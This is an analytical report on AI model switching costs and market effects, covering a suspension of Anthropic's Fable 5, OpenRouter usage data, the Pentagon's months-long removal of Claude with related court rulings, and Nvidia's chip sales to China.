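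They were less keen on Fable 5 itself. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, estimates AI model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses. In its July figures, as Willison reports them, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of spending and Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. It is unclear what these are percentages of, since the ten Claude models listed add up to only 63%. Either way, businesses spent less than a third as much on Fable 5 as on the older, cheaper Opus 4.8. Willison thinks the price put them off.

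Anthropic was also rationing Fable 5. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and Anthropic had planned to remove it from subscriptions because computing capacity was short. Willison (2026) noted on 12 July that the company had put off the removal again, and linked the delay to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reported that from 20 July Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, still at half of the limits, while other subscribers had to use credits. Low use in July could therefore reflect price, rationing or the new rival as easily as distrust. Three days of sales in June are also too few to serve as a baseline.

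Anthropic's rivals gained far more in tokens than in revenue. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 19 January 2026 and 23% in the week of 20 July. These models' weekly volume nearly tripled in that time, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's total grew almost eightfold.

Much of this shift came before the suspension. Open-weight models passed half of OpenRouter's tokens in February, according to *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models led for 30 consecutive weeks up to 22 November, so their lead must have begun around the start of May, about six weeks before the Commerce Department's letter.

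Widely quoted figures for Anthropic's share of OpenRouter may also predate the suspension. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), an August column in Fortune, puts Anthropic at about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of its spending. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a snapshot from 14 April, has almost the same numbers, 12.3% and 46.3%, so the column can't be used to show what happened after June.

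Z.ai kept its gains, though with a newer model. Its GLM 5.3 Flash ranked second on OpenRouter in the week of 5 October, with 12.2 trillion tokens (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). That was about 7% of the total, close to GLM-5.2's share at the end of June.

### Why token share and revenue differ

Much of the growth in tokens came from agents, programs that call a model many times per task and resend the earlier instructions and results each time. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, and that agents' share rose from 19% to 79%. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) adds that agent requests in October averaged about 86,000 tokens, while requests from accounts that behaved like human users averaged 3,500.

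Developers gave much of this bulk work to cheap models. OpenRouter's paying customers paid an average of $0.88 per million tokens in early January and $0.14 in late November. By November open-weight models handled 78% of all tokens, yet closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, according to ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026).

Suppose a customer sends 200 million input tokens a month to Opus 4.8, for $1,000, and then starts an agent that sends another 200 million a month to GLM-5.2, for $280. Ignoring the cost of output, Anthropic's share of the customer's tokens falls from 100% to 50% and its share of the spending from 100% to 78%, even though the customer hasn't left and Anthropic's revenue is unchanged.

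By autumn, however, the cheaper developers were winning revenue too. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, received 34% of spending on coding models through OpenRouter in the week of 9 November, up from about 4% in early December 2025. Coding is one of the main uses of Claude, so some of that money would probably have gone to Anthropic otherwise.

Anthropic's investors can use revenue to judge whether the business recovered. A government that wants the world's software to run on American models should also look at tokens, because they show which models developers are building with.

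### How fast developers move

A returning model needs time to win users back while its rivals improve. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured both effects with weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026, covering 451 products from 41 developers. It followed each model version from its fourth week on sale. Among versions that ranked with the most capable available at release, the median lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

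Buyers do not all react to a new model at once. In Zhang and colleagues' estimate, a model's share s in week t follows

ln s(t) = 0.88 ln s(t−1) + 0.12 ln s*(t),

where s* is the share it would have if every buyer chose afresh that week. The gap between the actual share and s*, measured in logarithms, shrinks by 12% a week and halves in about five and a half weeks. If this rate applied to Fable 5 after its return on 1 July, half of the gap would have closed by early August.

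But s* was also falling as new models came out. GPT-5.6 was released on 9 July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. At the average rate in the study, a frontier model loses about a sixth of its revenue share in 18 days even without a suspension. A fair test of recovery would compare Fable 5's share in August with the share it would have had by then without the suspension. Nobody can observe that second figure, and Fable 5's June share is a poor substitute. The estimate also comes from buyers who switched by choice over several weeks, whereas Fable 5's users lost access in one evening.

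### Adding a model without dropping another

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and examined how use of existing models changed after three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not obviously change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly, without a visible loss for the rivals he compared them with. Some new models apparently attract work that people had not been giving to any model, and GLM-5.2 may have done the same.

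Zhang and colleagues attribute much more of a model's decline to rivals than Fradkin does, partly because they added up losses over a year, while Fradkin compared a few weeks around each release. The two studies agree on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost three quarters of its revenue share within four weeks of its successor's release, according to Zhang and colleagues. Fradkin's method also assumes that nothing else important happened around each release, which was not true in June 2026, for example.

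Fradkin also found that users of the same application often divide their work among several models, which economists call multi-homing. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek also had substantial use. Developers who already have several models working can easily move tasks to another model during a suspension and move them back afterwards, but they may leave some with the new model.

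### Users who stay, and users who return

There is some direct evidence of people returning to a model they had stopped using. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use. It grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many were active in each later month. Users who stopped and later came back counted as active again, so a group's count could rise as well as fall.

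Most retention curves fell quickly. The groups with the highest retention, people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, still had about 40% of their users in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had found the first model able to do a particular job and built their systems around it. Among people who first tried DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, activity fell and then rose again around the third month. The researchers think these users tested the alternatives and decided DeepSeek suited them better.

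That is encouraging for a provider whose model has been unavailable, but those users had chosen to leave, and the data do not include their reasons for returning. Fable 5 also had only three days to attract a loyal first group. If the explanation is right, the people most likely to return in July were those who had found in June that Fable 5 could do something no other model could.

The same study found that models that were 10% cheaper had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. This compares different models, so it can't separate the effects of price and quality. The growth of cheap models in 2026 also suggests that customers became more willing to switch.

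### The cost of moving a long conversation

With each new question, a customer's software usually resends the entire earlier conversation to the model. A provider that has recently processed that text can cache the intermediate results, and then charges much less to read it again. A new provider has no such cache, so it charges the full price.

In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of staying with one model to the cost of moving to another. They sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had cached them and to an Alibaba Qwen model that had not, with twenty rounds at each of three lengths. Moving cost 1,225% more than staying for a history of 10,000 tokens, 2,412% more for 100,000 and 2,529% more for 200,000.

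These premiums are large mostly because developers who switch lose the old provider's cache discount. Without its cache, the DeepSeek model would have cost more than the Qwen model, even though the Qwen model split the same text into 38% more tokens. At 100,000 tokens, if the next question costs one cent with the old provider's cache, it would cost about 25 cents at the new provider and about 45 cents at the old provider without the cache.

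The premium is also temporary, because the new provider can cache the history after processing it once, which makes later questions cheaper. Fable 5's caches are unlikely to have survived 18 days offline, so a customer resuming an old conversation in July probably had to pay the full price once, whether it chose Fable 5 or a rival. For most customers, that charge is small compared with the engineering work of switching, which Lu and colleagues did not measure. They also tested only one pair of inexpensive models, so their percentages may not apply to Claude.

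### Customers outside the marketplace

OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch models. Zhang and colleagues note that its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer apps, such as ChatGPT. They expect companies that have tested a model in their own systems to switch more slowly. In consumer apps, the developer usually changes the default model for everyone on the day it releases a new one.

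Some evidence supports the first expectation. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that connects customers to many hosts. Older models such as Qwen2.5-72B kept substantial traffic after newer versions came out. Customers who have tested a model and adjusted their prompts to it have good reason to keep using it. But the data are a snapshot of demand and don't show when each customer switched models, and Li and colleagues warn against treating them as proof of inertia.

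Taboga writes that such a customer would have to rebuild its coding agents' permissions and connections to company software, as well as the prompts and tests its staff wrote to suit one model. He also notes that companies switch anyway when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Which customers leave, and which return

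The argument that customers switch providers easily rests on evidence that frontier models lose market share quickly and that marketplace users can easily try another model. It applies best to independent developers and the makers of coding tools. They can leave within hours and return just as fast, so a short suspension does little lasting damage to their relationship with a provider. But they will return only if the model is still worth its price, and a rival can catch up in a few weeks.

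Companies that process very large volumes have a different reason to switch models. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cost of switching is mostly fixed while the savings grow with use, so a heavy user can recover the cost within weeks and a light user may never do so. A suspension could push a heavy user to make a switch it was already considering to save money. Lifting the suspension would not bring it back, because the new model would still cost less.

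When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, subscribers to its own app could select the model again without rebuilding anything, subject to the new limits. They could also cancel and subscribe elsewhere, but OpenRouter's data would not show that.

The argument that customers are slow to switch fits organisations that must test and approve a model before using it. Eighteen days is probably too short for most of them to approve a replacement, and in June they could keep using older Claude models in the meantime. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel held steady, as one would expect if many of its customers behaved this way. After a longer or wider ban, the same caution would make these organisations slow to return to Anthropic once they had approved a replacement.

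## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has to approve software before its staff can use it on secret networks. In February 2026 its leaders ordered it to stop using Claude within six months. This took about seven months, even though engineers can replace one model with another in minutes. Few other large customers have had to stop using a model by a fixed date, so the case gives a rough measure of how hard it is for an institution to switch models when it can't just change a name in its code, the way OpenRouter's developers can.

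### From the order to the exit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to drop those as well, and Anthropic refused the day before.

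On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The military got six months to phase it out (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Shortly after Anthropic's deadline passed, Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). He added in a post that the decision was final (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026).

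Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was therefore 2 September.

The Pentagon missed the deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, built by the software company Palantir. In early October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using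 Claude, but people who spoke to the BBC said that Claude had still been in Maven only days earlier.

These accounts of Maven conflict. Both might be partly right if Palantir had installed a new model months earlier while some older workflows still used Claude, but neither side has said this happened. Michael also had reason to present the move as nearly complete, because the department was defending the ban in court.

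### Why replacing a model took months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models and installing new ones is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Most of the delay came from the work required before and after the swap.

Any replacement for Claude must pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified system. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Claude needed a separate authorisation, which it received in June 2025, to handle sensitive but unclassified material in the cloud. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on Pentagon systems "takes months and months and months".

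The Pentagon also had no approved alternative ready. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply those networks, but its models still had to be brought into service. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

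Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. A second approved model could have saved the Pentagon months.

Then engineers have to rebuild the software around the model. Claude turned large flows of data into readable intelligence, and staff must disconnect each of these data links and rebuild it for the new model. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, Palantir had built many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) in Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rewrite parts of its software. Other developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said some staff had meanwhile gone back to doing Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

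Retraining staff takes the longest to show results. People who use a model for months learn which prompts it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn, who studies the tendency to trust machines too much, worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The most skilled users have the most to relearn because they built the most elaborate workflows.

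Much of this work has to happen in order. Engineers can't finish a workflow on a classified network until the replacement is approved to run there, and users can't learn how the replacement behaves until the workflow is working. A delay in approval therefore delays both of these later steps.

### How the early estimates compare with the outcome

| Estimate | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
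| Six months, to 27 August | Trump and Hegseth, 27 February | The Pentagon had moved about 90% two weeks after the deadline |
| At most 180 days, to 2 September | Pentagon chief information officer, 6 March | The Pentagon had moved about 90% eight days after the deadline |
| More than a month before the move could start | Cameron Stanley, 17 March | Tests of replacements were still going on in June |
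| 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, March | The Pentagon reported a complete exit after about seven months |

The politicians' deadline proved more accurate than the contractor's estimate. But Saunders was describing the certification of a whole replacement system, and many of the Pentagon's systems may have kept their existing approval and changed only the model. The department also decides how fast to approve software for its own networks, and Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked. It is unclear whether officials shortened the security reviews or only gave them priority.

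The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If teams moved the easy work first, the remaining 10% could contain the systems with the most custom software.

Even after the migration is finished, staff may not be able to do as much as before. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. But in March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The newer models may have improved since then. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the limits of the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the model to their email.

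Smaller organisations moved sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within about a week of the ban, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and begun to replace it. Many of them depended on large defence contracts, so they read the order strictly. How long they took to finish replacing Claude is unknown.

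### Waiting for the order to be reversed

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some colleagues were deliberately "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would reach a deal before the six months ran out. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back soon.

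Such delay can make sense even for someone who thinks the order will probably stand. Suppose that moving costs a team 100, that moving back after a reversal would cost another 50, and that leaving the move to the last minute adds 40. If p is the probability of a reversal before the deadline, the expected costs are

- 100 + 50p for moving now
- 140(1 − p) for waiting.

Waiting is cheaper when p is above about 0.21. This is the option value of delay for the person who has to carry out the policy. A team that finds Claude better than the alternatives has another reason to wait, because it can keep using Claude in the meantime. Fear of punishment gives staff a reason to act sooner, and one official said they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

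The government gave its staff conflicting signals about whether it would reverse its ban on Claude. Michael said publicly in March that he saw little chance of renewed talks, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Privately, the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban and said the two sides were "very close". By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

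Delay also makes a reversal easier, because teams that have not moved off Claude have nothing to undo. An official who wants quick compliance has to convince people that the order will last, which is harder while negotiations continue.

Waiting helped agencies outside the Pentagon, though because of a court order rather than a deal. By spring, a judge had temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing its wider ban, and MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could keep working with those agencies while the case went on. There was no reversal inside the Pentagon. The evidence of deliberate delay there consists of a few anonymous interviews from March, so nobody can say how much of the seven months was due to it and how much to certification and engineering.

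### What the government and Anthropic argue

The government says the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful missions. In the memorandum that justified the ban, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the new contract term and its ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

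Anthropic replied that its two restrictions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It suggested that the episode abroad reflected a misunderstanding. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against using Anthropic.

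Both sides' arguments depend partly on how much control Anthropic has over a model after delivering it. The restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model. The government eventually backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access. But a customer that wants to keep up with the technology needs new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one.

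### Two courts and two bans

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, six months after the original order. Her case covered the designation under section 3252 (a defence procurement law), Trump's order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement law. She noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use another law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order still left the Pentagon free to choose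 another supplier.

A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit. The case concerned the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines a supply-chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this covers a supplier with good motives, and that Anthropic's training could prevent Claude from doing what the military needs. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its contract terms.

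The rulings can stand together because they concern different measures. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

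On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

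The court cases took almost as long as the migration. Lin reached a final ruling after 171 days and the appeals court after 200, while the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during a war. Because the exclusion stayed in force, about 90% of the work had moved before the appeals court ruled. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, the exclusion will be fully reversed in law, but to reverse it in practice the Pentagon would have to want Claude back, reconnect it and retrain its users.

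### Banks, hospitals and foreign ministries

A bank faces some of the same difficulties in switching AI suppliers as the Pentagon. It may have to test a model and document the risks before using it for important decisions, and its staff build prompts and software to suit one supplier. But a bank does not normally run its AI on classified networks, so it can choose from more suppliers and may already have approved a second one. A customer like this would probably need less than seven months to switch, unless its regulator also has to approve the change.

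Hospitals resemble the Pentagon most in their need to retrain staff when they switch models. A doctor who has learned to catch one model's mistakes may miss another's, and a missed mistake could harm a patient. But a hospital has far less bargaining power. The Pentagon could speed up its own approvals, and OpenAI signed a contract with it within hours. A hospital with only a few engineers may have to wait for its software supplier to switch models.

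The Pentagon also had unusually good conditions for an orderly exit. It set its own deadline and could overrun it, and its classified version of Claude kept running throughout. A bank or hospital that uses a hosted model could lose access in an evening, as Fable 5's users did in June. It would then have to spend months testing and rebuilding without the service, or with a weaker substitute.

A foreign ministry's security rules are the closest to the Pentagon's, since it also handles secret material and may have few approved models. But if Washington ordered the cut-off, the ministry could not extend the deadline. Its staff might also delay switching to another model in the hope of a reversal, which would be much riskier if the service had already stopped.

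## Nvidia chip sales to China

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. The government began granting licences that summer, and in December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far more powerful chip. Sales never recovered, because Washington could not make Beijing let the chips in. Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from the H20 in the quarter of the ban and about $50 million in the first full quarter after licensing began. By November 2026 it had stopped shipping the H200.

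### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and sold it with the Biden administration's approval. The US government imposed a new export control on the chip on 9 April 2025 and gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its stock, according to VectorShift's transcript of the company's results call that May. Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. It also had to forgo $2.5 billion of shipments planned for that quarter, The Decoder reported. It expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the call.

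Nvidia recovered a little of this. In May it had said the H20 had no market outside China, but the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). It also released $180 million, or 4% of the write-down, from the money it had set aside against unsold H20s.

The government reopened sales in stages. It began reviewing H20 licence applications in late July, about three and a half months after the ban, and granted some over the following weeks. In August the administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds (Fortune, 2025), but by 27 August it had published no regulation requiring this, and Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s could ship in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

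They did not ease. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In the quarter to late October, H20 sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's page on the November earnings call. Kress said that sizeable orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

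Nvidia's results can't show which of the two mattered more. Price also put some buyers off. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chinese companies were reluctant to buy the RTX 6000D, another product Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules, because it cost too much for its performance.

### The H200 licences

Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The government had asked for a 15% share on the H20, but it took its share on the H200 through a 25% tariff, which was a firmer method. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and the chips passed through the United States, where the government charged the tariff before they went on to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops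 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The first H200s reached China in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). That was between three and a half and just over six months after the January rule. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue that quarter, or less than $0.9 billion. In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China, about 2% of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue Nvidia reported.

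On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before (he has since returned), and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Washington had issued new export rules the day before. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, spoke more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

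| Decision | Date | Shipments to China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US requires a licence for the H20 | 9 April 2025 | Stopped at once |
| US begins reviewing H20 licences | Late July 2025 | None by 27 August, very few by late October |
| Trump agrees to H200 sales | December 2025 | None for at least four months |
| BIS begins case-by-case review of the H200 | 15 January 2026 | First chips between late April and 26 July |
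| Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 | 17 November 2026 | None planned |

Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to these sales. Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its February 2026 outlook, a month after the rule changed, and again in May and late August. The August forecast came a month into a quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion there. The zero forecasts meant only that the company was not counting on permission from Beijing or Washington. Kress's statement in November that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence.

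### Beijing's limits on imports

In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had entered through intermediaries.

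It is unclear who owns the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China over two quarters totalled less than $3.3 billion. Even at $11,400 each, the price of a much weaker Nvidia card, 600,000 chips would have cost $6.8 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as licensed sales to China, or the two people overestimated its size.

In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the H200 for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running a finished model.

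This division suits China. It relies on foreign chips most for training, because its own can't yet match the H200. Inference gives Chinese chipmakers a large market for the chips they can already make. By rationing imports instead of banning them, Beijing can supply its AI developers and still keep customers for its domestic chip industry.

Chinese companies seem to want far more Nvidia chips than they can get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These cards are weak enough to meet American export rules, and the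 buyers plan to use them mostly for inference.

The companies have probably ordered more cards than they expect to receive. Kwon puts total Chinese orders above 6 million cards, while Nvidia can make at most about 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have reason to order more than they need. Commercial deliveries are not due until early 2027, so Beijing and Washington both have time to intervene.

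Still, Chinese demand has changed sharply since 2025. The RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which the same market had avoided a year earlier. Nvidia has since discontinued the older card, and its price in China has doubled. Chinese companies turned away from Nvidia after the H20 ban but came back once computing power became scarce enough. For the H200, their own government then became the main obstacle.

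Resuming chip sales to China therefore requires the agreement of the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia and the customer. Anthropic, by contrast, needed only the US government's agreement to restore Fable 5, and users could then select the model again.

### The chips that a ban leaves behind

The United States can stop further chip shipments to China within a day, as it did in April 2025, but it has no practical way to collect chips already in Chinese data centres. Their owners do not need Nvidia's permission to use them, so the chips keep running until they fail or their owners replace them.

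Tracking a smuggled chip is not enough to recover it, because even if Nvidia located the chip in China, somebody there would have to hand it over. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

How long a stock of chips would stay useful depends on how long the chips last and how quickly newer ones improve. The public evidence on both comes largely from Nvidia. In November 2025 the company said that its customers were still fully using chips from its Ampere generation, introduced in 2020. This suggests a service life of at least five years, although many of those chips shipped after 2020. Nvidia had an interest in making this claim, because investors were asking how fast its products lose value.

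Nvidia claimed in August 2025 that its GB300 trained models seven times faster than the H100, an earlier chip from the same generation as the H200, called Hopper. The GB300 began shipping just under three years after Hopper, so the claimed gain is roughly a doubling in training speed each year.

Suppose a country has 200,000 advanced chips when sales stop, about the most that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve. Suppose also that each chip lasts five years and that new chips double in speed every year. After t years, the 200,000 old chips do the same training work as 200,000 ÷ 2^t new ones.

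| Years after sales stop | Chips running, if all arrived just before the ban | Chips running, if they arrived evenly over five years | New chips equal to the stock in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 25,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the ban is meant to keep American developers ahead, it starts working quickly. After three years, an American company could match the whole stock with 25,000 new chips. H200s would be further behind from the start, because their generation was already more than three years old when the first ones reached China. By Nvidia's figure, 200,000 H200s would, on arrival, train models about as fast as 29,000 GB300s.

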